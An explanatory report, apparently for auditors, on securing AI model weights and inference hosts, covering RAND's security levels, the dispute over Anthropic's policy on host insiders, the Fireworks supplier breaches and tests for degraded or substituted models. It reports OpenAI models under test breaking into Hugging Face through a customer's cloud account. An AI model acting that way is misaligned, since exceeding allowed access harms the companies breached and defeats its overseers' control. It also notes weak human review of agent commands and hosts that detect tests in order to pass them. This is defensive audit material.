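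These numbers shrink if the same model runs at ten sites. A thief with access to all ten could copy a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 23 days without exceeding any site's limit. Rounding the weights first, to shrink them to a quarter of their size, would cut that to about six days. The developer therefore has to set limits for the model as a whole, which it can't easily do if different hosts run the sites.

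Anthropic puts outbound limits first among the ten weight-security controls in its February 2026 risk report, and says they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. Thiergart and colleagues go further and want the limit built into hardware, where it would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. They acknowledge that this works only while models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Their rules would require any larger transfer to travel on encrypted disks, which they admit might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

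RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on network output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The case for them looks strongest for inference, where the legitimate output is text, and weakest for research, where people routinely move large files. These limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building in either case.

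### Two people for every copy

Two-person access means nobody can open or move the weights alone. In the simplest version, a colleague has to approve the request. A stronger version splits the key so that neither person's part works without the other's. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

A two-person rule depends on the second person paying attention. Inattention may already be a problem in how Anthropic reviews its coding agent. Employees often review the commands the agent wants to run, but the February report describes that review as weak even against harmful commands with simple disguises, probably because nearly every command is harmless and the reviewers have become less careful. Approvals for weight access are rarer and more serious, so reviewers may be more careful with them.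 An auditor could test this by submitting a few requests that should be rejected.

Approved access can also allow more than it appears to. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight at a time, which someone could run repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND therefore recommends that even trusted employees have no direct access to the weight file and instead use reviewed software that does only what their work needs, such as accepting and returning text.

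RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better software interfaces would ease the conflict by letting people do their work without being able to copy the weights.

Most of these approval rules apply to the developer's own staff. The second approver is an Anthropic employee, and only devices that Anthropic manages may log in. A host's technician doesn't make a request in that system before opening a server cabinet, so the developer depends on the host to have a similar rule and follow it.

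### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of RAND's measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption; a log of who opened the weights and when |
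| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; control over every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A few central stores; no machines shared with other organisations; access only through hardened software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for weights in production use |

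The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each later one. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor can use them to compare hosts but shouldn't treat them as a pass mark.

For hosts, the important jump is from SL2 to SL3. A standard cloud provider's data centre meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guarding buildings. At SL3, RAND calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud (Amazon's separate cloud for government work), "not standard AWS". It also calls for the developer or a high-end security firm to guard the site, not the building's owner. A developer that rents a competitor's data hall and relies on the competitor to guard it doesn't meet that condition.

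Later work has concentrated on SL5, the top level. In 2025 IFP, an American think tank, proposed a national sprint towards SL5 that builds directly on RAND's report. The task force behind the *SL5 Standard* started in March 2025 and published its first draft a year later. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion and several years. The weights would sit in isolated "weight enclaves", each within one building. Only specially vetted staff could enter the protected area without an escort, always in pairs. The network would have no outside connections, so the design suits a developer's internal research but couldn't serve ordinary customers over the internet.

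RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) deals more directly with a host's business. In 2024 RAND had said that SL5 was not possible, but by August 2026 it was describing SL5 data centers for running finished models, which it says companies can build now with proven technology. This is possible partly because the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people can enter. RAND recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Two weeks earlier, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) had extended the security levels to research know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

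### Could a host's executives take Claude's weights?

In November 2025 Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced that Claude would run in Microsoft's data centres. On the same day Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted an argument there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

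1. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised that certain models would be highly protected against most attackers who tried to steal the weights. It named corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
2. That includes espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy exempted about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop novel attacks, but an attack by a host wouldn't need novel methods. It also exempted "sophisticated insiders", a term that Habryka took to cover only Anthropic's own people.
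3. Claude is available in many of those companies' cloud regions, so its weights must sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. If a senior executive at one of the three ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to a machine that held the weights. It could alter entry logs or send a new copy to a different machine.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

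Habryka complained that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written promise, but didn't call the company's choice especially reckless. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for partners, but couldn't discuss particular partnerships. If those protections stop a host's executives, the fifth step fails. Clinton didn't say in the reply that they do, and applying the same standard everywhere doesn't help if the standard leaves out this kind of attack. When Habryka followed up, Clinton pointed to a May 2025 policy update that excluded all sophisticated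 insiders. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, disputed the second step and said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a plan before AI became far more capable. In his view, the policy's main concern at current capability levels was to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a theft by Microsoft wouldn't add much to that danger.

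### Who counts as an insider

The disagreement then centred on the meaning of "insider". Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider as an insider with persistent access, or the ability to request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights", but hadn't said whether an insider must work for Anthropic. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic's own people would outnumber the outsiders in the group, and he didn't think thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to the weights.

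Habryka thought authorisation was irrelevant because a thief ignores permissions. Hardly anyone at a cloud company is authorised to read Claude's weights, but many people can physically reach the machines. Karnofsky then explained that he had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't say why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

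That answer weakens Anthropic's defence. Under this definition, a data-centre technician without permission to read the weights isn't an insider, and so isn't exempt. If the technician steals the weights on an executive's orders, the theft is corporate espionage, which the policy covers. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident. The dispute had moved from the definition of "insider" to Habryka's fifth step, which is a question of fact.

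Another participant defended the cloud companies on that step. AWS designs its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its servers, so that no AWS employee can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in those claims. The review is better evidence than speculation, but it covers only one company's design. Habryka replied that data-centre hardware has a long history of failing against people with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent this. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by hiring testers, with the host's consent, to try to extract dummy weights from a machine.

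Habryka's reading of the policy seems more natural, because a promise to protect against corporate spies would be odd if it silently left out the companies with the easiest access. Karnofsky's broader use of "insider" has some support in security practice, and a reader who searched RAND's 2024 report found hints of both meanings. RAND's SL3 mostly avoids the problem because it covers both insiders and industrial spies.

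Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its risk report from the same month explains that the earlier lists of required controls had proved too rigid. The report still says that Anthropic protects its more dangerous models against corporate espionage, and it still excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by their access to systems that process weights. It says that defending against them would take more security investment than Anthropic has made so far. Neither the report nor Anthropic's lists of changes to later versions of the policy, up to 3.3 in May 2026, addresses whether a host's employees count as sophisticated insiders. The next risk report, from August, revised the appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on it, attributes much of the change throughout the report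 to concern about AI models' hacking abilities.

Other developers' frameworks had a similar gap in 2024, when RAND found that voluntary policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, often defined their levels by which attackers to keep out but hadn't yet set concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy didn't say who was in scope at a host, and Habryka's counts under the two readings of it differed by a factor of 20 or more. A developer could avoid this ambiguity for its own models by stating in its policy whether the host's employees, executives and contractors are in scope, and by recording each person's employer in the custody record.

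## Breaches that come through a provider's suppliers

A breach at a fourth party, meaning a supplier's supplier, can expose a customer's data even when nobody breaks into the direct supplier. Suppose a law firm keeps its case notes in Notion, an online workspace with a built-in AI assistant. Before signing up, the firm sends Notion a questionnaire about encryption, staff access and past breaches, and Notion gives good, truthful answers. The firm could still have lost data in autumn 2026, when intruders stole transcripts of conversations with Notion's assistant without breaking into Notion. They took them from Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for Notion, which they had probably entered through a cloud company that hosted some of its machines. To the law firm, Notion is the third party, Fireworks the fourth and the cloud company the fifth.

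The questionnaire misses this because it asks about Notion's own systems. The firm can add a question about how Notion vets its suppliers, but the answer will probably describe a review procedure and leave out the machines where Fireworks' engineers test new code. The firm can't ask Fireworks directly because the two have no contract, and Notion can't ask the cloud company for the same reason.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

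Fireworks, a California inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, lets other companies run and fine-tune open-weight models. ITPro reported in *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* that on 6 October 2026 Fireworks noticed someone using its internal credentials without permission. Between 7 and 9 October it notified the customers it believed were affected, and on the 9th it published a security bulletin.

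According to the bulletin, the intruder had read *environment variables*, settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys, in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, personal information or inference traffic, as reported in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

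The second intrusion began at a supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the company on 23 October. The next day the intruder used access gained in that attack to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks said it detected the activity the same day. The article quotes Fireworks' bulletin at length but doesn't name the cloud company.

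Fireworks updated its bulletin on 9 November to say that the first breach had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The Russian business magazine Инк reported that the billing data included addresses, invoices and payment history, but not bank card numbers. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks said it had seen no effect on its inference service, which by default keeps no customer data.

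The stolen "incomplete models" won't run as they stand, but they could still contain everything that was secret. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model often produces only a small add-on file, and the rest of the model is free to download. If the thief took that file, the missing parts could all be public. It is unclear how much was missing, or from whose models.

### What Uber, Notion and Cursor lost

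Uber's investigators dated the theft of its data to 7 October, during the first breach. The theft did not involve the cloud company. The intruder took images of driver's licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth, from cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work and that Uber's security team oversaw. According to Uber's filing with the attorney general of Iowa, quoted by ITPro, alerts were on but none went off because the intruder used valid credentials and a permitted flow of data.

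Fireworks noticed the intrusion on 6 October, but the stolen credentials apparently still worked the next day. The known number of victims also grew. Early filings in three states covered 7,870 people, and ITPro later counted at least 16,236. A filing in Oregon put the number notified at 149,346, according to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026).

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models for its assistant and to sort users' chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. Notion said they affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most didn't identify the author or the workspace. They contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas*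 (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, and that Notion didn't explain in its notice why the transcripts were in storage.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had the longest chain of consequences. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code*, the intruder got that key and copied records of old coding sessions, some of which contained passwords and keys. The intruder used those to get into some of Cursor's internal business tools, which held more credentials, including ones that users had sent to customer support. On 29 October the intruder used a stolen Cursor credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 people installed it in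 about 11 hours. The tampered extension tried to give the intruder remote access to their computers, though Cursor said an essential step would have failed on most of them.

Anthropic had no part in this failure, but someone who wanted its coding tool could still get a harmful copy because of a key held by an inference provider. It is unclear which of the two intrusions exposed Cursor's key, but the first seems more likely because Fireworks has said that intrusion reached stored secrets.

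### When each company found out

| Company | Data taken | Supplier told it | It knew what was lost | It told the people affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | 9 October | 13 October | 10 November (date of its Iowa filing) |
| Notion | 24 October, probably | 2 November | 8 November | 9 November |
| Cursor | By 29 October | Unclear | Unclear | 30 October (bad extension); 13 November (the link to Fireworks) |

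Notion learned the extent of the breach in stages. On 2 November Fireworks told it that attackers had reached a small set of data, which at first appeared to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final list of affected data, which included the chat transcripts. Notion contacted customers on 9 November. On 11 November it cancelled the Notion keys it had found in users' messages.

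Disconnecting on 3 November was sensible, but it couldn't get back what the thief had already taken. Deleting the files before anyone knew that real data was involved may also have made it harder to work out what was lost.

If the thief took the transcripts on 24 October, Notion's customers waited 16 days to hear about it. Fireworks confirmed the list after 15 days, and Notion told its customers a day later. At Uber, most of the delay came after Fireworks' notice, which arrived two days after the theft. Uber confirmed the loss four days later, and its Iowa filing is dated 28 days after that. A notice period in Fireworks' contracts could have shortened Notion's wait but would have done little to speed up notice to Uber's drivers.

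These delays matter most for stolen keys, because the owner can cancel a key but can't take back a driver's licence number. The security firm Wiz traced two companies whose keys leaked through one of the AI platforms breached that autumn. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use, at the victims' expense, began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. A warning after two days, like Uber's, would have left time to cancel both keys before the heavy use began, but one after nine days, like Notion's, would not.

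Public statements also lagged behind what individual customers knew. By 13 October Uber had established that the intruder had taken personal data, but on 7 November Infobae was still reporting Fireworks' original statement that it had no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Fireworks may have believed this, since the files were in Uber's storage and it is unclear whether Uber shared its findings with Fireworks. Even so, a customer who relied on the statement would have been misinformed for about a month.

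### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. They got in through a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company that runs code for developers. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the breach but not which model the system used.

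The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or the small applications it hosts, and it checked that the software packages it distributes were clean. It had not yet determined whether the breach affected partner or customer data. The finding on tampering is important because many people download these models and would have received any altered copies. But it does not cover private models, so a company that keeps one at Hugging Face would have had to ask separately whether anyone had copied it.

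The cloud company in the Fireworks case was a supplier, so Fireworks could have listed it and asked it questions. Modal doesn't seem to have supplied anything to Hugging Face in this incident. If it didn't, even a complete list of Hugging Face's suppliers would have left out both Modal and OpenAI. A review of Hugging Face's own defences might have helped, as might a review at OpenAI of what its models could reach during tests.

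Hugging Face's dependence on suppliers also affected its response. Its staff wanted AI help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, but the frontier models they tried first refused because the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. An auditor can ask in advance whether a host could investigate a breach if an outside AI service refused to help.

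### What an audit could have found beforehand

The public record on Fireworks shows that the development machines were at an outside cloud company and that someone who controlled them could get at customer data. It doesn't show whether Fireworks' security certificates covered those machines. A company can leave development systems outside a certificate's scope, so an auditor who saw only the certificate might have known nothing about them.

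It is also partly a guess that the test systems held customer data. Fireworks may have copied real transcripts to its development machines, or those machines may have held credentials that opened storage elsewhere. The early belief that the stolen files were synthetic test data points towards the first explanation, since it suggests Fireworks' staff thought that part of the system held nothing real. An auditor could have checked for both by searching the machines for real customer records and listing every store their credentials could open.

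The evidence on excessive access is stronger. After the breaches, Fireworks replaced credentials, improved its logging, tightened the rules for creating new credentials and removed unnecessary elevated privileges, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Those privileges must have existed before the breaches, and a routine review of permissions should have found them. The age of the stolen credentials is unknown, so calling them long-lived is an inference. However, Cursor's shared storage held mostly 2025 data, so in October 2026 the key still opened records at least nine months old, which Cursor could have found without asking Fireworks.

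Trend Micro, a security company, described a related weakness in a breach at the web-hosting platform Vercel. Anyone with internal access to Vercel could read customers' stored credentials unless the customer had marked them as sensitive. Customers of such platforms can check this setting themselves.

It is also unknown whether Fireworks gave its customers a list of subcontractors that included the cloud company. Cursor's data-use page does name Fireworks among its inference providers, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the page, *Third-Party Inference Provider Temporary Data Access*. A careful Cursor customer could therefore have learned that Cursor used Fireworks, but would have needed Fireworks' own list to identify the cloud company.

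This analysis benefits from hindsight. Nobody has published a comparison with inference providers that were not breached, and those may have had just as many stale keys and poorly protected test machines. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, and found neither a common flaw nor enough evidence to attribute the incidents to a single group. Attackers often targeted keys that customers had stored on the platforms, so the first thing for an auditor to look for is probably a customer's own keys held by a supplier.

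### Mapping the fourth parties

A full map of a company's suppliers quickly becomes too large to audit. If the company and every firm in its supply chain had 20 suppliers (an invented but plausible figure), the company would have up to 400 fourth parties and 8,000 fifth parties. The map therefore has to start with the assets worth stealing, which are the model weights and their decryption keys for a developer, and prompts, files and passwords for most customers. The developer or customer then asks its direct supplier which other companies' staff, machines or programs can access each asset, including in testing and development.

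A supplier's purpose is a poor guide to how much risk it poses. If Fireworks had listed its cloud company, the entry might have read "hosting for research machines", and a reviewer at Notion could easily have skipped it. OpenAI had a similar problem in November 2025, when someone broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that measured how people used OpenAI's developer website. Mixpanel had nothing to do with running models, but ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the thief got the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other vendors.

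The supplier map should also include former suppliers. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, intruders used stolen accounts at Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter the AWS accounts of dozens of its customers. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* reports that some of those customers had stopped using the access they had granted Qubole but had never withdrawn it. A list of every outside account that could still log in would have revealed this access. A questionnaire wouldn't have, because few companies send one to a supplier they have stopped using.

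For each outside party, the map should record which credential it uses, what that credential gives access to, when it expires and when anyone last used it. The map should list support systems separately. In August 2025, thieves who had broken into Salesloft, the company behind a website chatbot, used its access to copy support records from hundreds of companies. One was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which searched its stolen records and found 104 keys to its own service. The thieves took the data between 12 and 17 August, and Cloudflare heard about it on 23 August.

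Sending less data to suppliers also limits what a breach can expose. Cursor offers a Privacy Mode, and the stolen session records came only from users who hadn't turned it on.

The map will go out of date, and a supplier may fill it in carelessly. A customer can test it by asking the supplier, without warning, which outside companies could reach the customer's data that day, and timing the answer. In the actual breach, Notion took six days from the first warning to learn that the stolen files included its users' chats.

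## Errors in how a host runs a model, and how to detect them

An *implementation error* is a fault in how a host runs a model that changes the model's outputs while the service stays up. It can happen without a security breach. Customers notice an outage within minutes because requests fail, but an implementation error is harder to notice because replies arrive on time and mostly look normal. Some replies are worse than the model should produce, and customers tend to blame the model.

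In *model substitution*, the host deliberately runs a smaller model than it advertises, or rounds the weights more coarsely than it admits, to save money. The symptoms are the same as those of an accidental error, so customers can't tell from the answers whether the host meant it. Intent still matters when choosing a test, because a host that has made a mistake will usually help find it, while a cheating host will try to recognise the test and run the model as advertised until the test ends.

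### Where the answers can change

Two hosts can load identical weights and still give different answers. One possible cause is the choice of server. Large services keep separate groups of servers for different jobs, such as ordinary requests and very long documents, and a request sent to the wrong group may get a worse answer.

The server then uses a *chat template* to lay out the conversation as one piece of text, with markers for who is speaking. Models learn one exact layout in training, so a small mistake here can greatly degrade the model's output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On 4,000 test requests, the model made 1,286 valid *tool calls* (structured requests to run a search or another program) and no invalid ones on Moonshot's own service,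 but only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

The engineer found three causes. vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty earlier messages to lists, and the template pasted the lists' programming notation into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded entire tool calls if their identifiers differed slightly from Moonshot's format. Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but the model still sometimes called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with an extra component that doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

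Number format can also change a model's output. Many hosts compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if two candidate tokens have scores of 20.05 and 20.01, both scores round to 20 and the difference between them is lost. If this leads to a different token being chosen, all the text after it can change.

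A compiler translates the host's program into instructions for a particular chip, and may change the order or the precision of the arithmetic. Because of rounding, a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added, so even honest hosts get slightly different numbers, and any test has to allow for these differences.

Finally, the model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the sampling code draws one. Two common settings control the draw. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and top-p discards the least likely ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores for one Kimi model came from hosts and testers using the wrong settings, and Moonshot's own service now enforces the right ones.

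### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped for several weeks.

| Fault | Cause | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix released 4 September and complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
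| Corrupted text | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | No figure published |
| Token selection | New sampling code exposed a compiler bug on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September | No figure published |

The corrupted-text fault was the easiest to see because Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that Anthropic had earlier said the problems with the Opus models lasted 56.5 hours.

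The routing fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's next one was likely to go there too.

The token-selection fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Two parts of the program used different numerical precisions, so they did not always rank the same token highest. The engineers added a workaround, and in August 2025 they replaced it with what they thought was a proper repair. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which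 operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact search, whose speed penalty turned out to be much smaller than it had once been.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and a trial on a small group of servers or users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark scores hardly changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change, which had made the routing fault much worse.

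A benchmark could have revealed little about the misrouting. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly but gets every misrouted question wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 0.64 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop between two runs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs nearly 50,000 questions in each run.

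Customers who bought Claude through other clouds were much less affected. On Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults affected neither platform.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

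Complaints returned in March 2026, but this time the model and the inference software were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in products built on the model, mainly the company's coding tool.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they objected, so this was a product decision rather than a fault. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the change cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which left Claude forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader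 set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It affected only stale sessions, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff trying to reproduce it. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

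Daily tests of Anthropic's API that spring would not have detected these changes, because they didn't affect the API. Tests need to go through the same product or interface as the work they are meant to protect, so a company whose programmers use Claude Code needs to test Claude Code.

### Google's misdirected replies

On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that some answers on Vertex AI were going to the wrong recipients. The models ran correctly. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies (programs that pass requests along) mishandled requests with a particular optional header. A proxy could then lose its place in a stream of replies and return one request's answer to a later request.

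The fault affected Claude, Mistral and AI21 models, open-weight models that Google hosted, and some models that customers had deployed themselves. Google's own Gemini models were not affected. Google fixed the Claude service by 26 September and the rest by 28 September. It published its notice on 21 October, four weeks after the discovery. The notice rated the fault as medium severity and described the number of misdirected answers as limited, but did not give a figure or state when the fault began.

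This was a breach of confidentiality as well as an error, since an answer can repeat private material from the question. A customer can test for the error by putting a random word in each test prompt and asking the model to repeat the word. A reply unrelated to the prompt may be the answer to someone else's prompt, although the test is unlikely to catch a very rare fault.

### How many checks are enough

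Suppose a host degrades a fraction f of requests at random, and a tester can always tell a degraded answer from a good one. The chance that all n checks miss the problem is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A tester needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of detection if the host degrades 5% of requests, and 299 if it degrades 1%. The number of checks depends on the fraction of requests degraded and hardly at all on how many requests the host serves.

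At the rates Anthropic published, 18 perfect checks would have been enough to detect the routing fault in its worst hour. It would have taken 373 checks at the 0.8% rate of early August, 1,663 at the Bedrock peak, and about 750,000 at the highest rate on Vertex AI. Sticky routing makes these figures too low for a tester who asks many questions in one conversation. If the conversation stays on one server, 59 questions are little better than a single check, so each check has to start a new session, preferably from a different account.

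Real checks also miss some degraded answers. If a check recognises one with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured d for their own method, described below. At worst, it flagged 42% of answers when the host had swapped a large model for a small one, and 1.3% when the host had used an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one.

| Share of requests degraded | Perfect check | Check that catches 42% | Check that catches 1.3% |
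|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 59 | 142 | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | about 23,000 |

Checks can also flag an honest host. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 299 checks will produce about three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A host that degrades 1% of its requests would produce about six alarms on average, even if the check never missed a bad answer. One alarm is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to decide in advance how many will count as evidence of degradation.

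### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

The most direct test is to send the same prompts to the host and to a copy of the model that the tester trusts, such as the developer's own service. Moonshot AI does this for Kimi, which many hosts sell access to. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi's performance as inconsistent across hosts and hard for customers to check.

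Moonshot's first test focused on tool calls. It replays a fixed set of prompts and compares whether the model stopped or called a tool, and what the call contained, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier* in the documentation for EvalScope, a model-testing toolkit.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six tests. One takes five minutes and checks whether the model can read text in images. Another uses competition mathematics problems with very long answers, which tend to expose rounding errors and memory faults that short answers hide. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find mistakes before customers do.

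Performance also varies between hosts for models other than Kimi. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ndurner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a personal newsletter, reports that Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading host on a set of hard science questions, and that scores have since improved.

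Some differences in such comparisons are noise. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* attributes the gap between its own score and the official service's, on a benchmark that simulates customers, to noise. This explanation favors Fireworks, but it is plausible, and a tester can check it by running the official service twice and comparing the two scores.

The method also assumes that the reference is sound. In August 2025, a tester who used Anthropic's own service as the reference for Bedrock would have found a difference and probably blamed Amazon, although Anthropic's service had the worse faults. Keeping answers from an earlier date or using a third host would help show which service had changed.

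A cheating host can pass a published test by recognising its prompts and sending them to the genuine model. A customer can make this much harder by testing with prompts from its own past work, which the host can't tell from ordinary requests.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner, of the Prague University of Economics and Business, developed a cheaper comparison in *One Token Is Enough* (2026). When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model favours certain numbers, and the pattern of its answers works as a fingerprint. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

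Bruckner asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in four languages, using 40 prompts in total. Bruckner then measured the distance between fingerprints, or patterns of answers, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no answers in common). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models. The survey collected 326,047 replies and cost $34.44.

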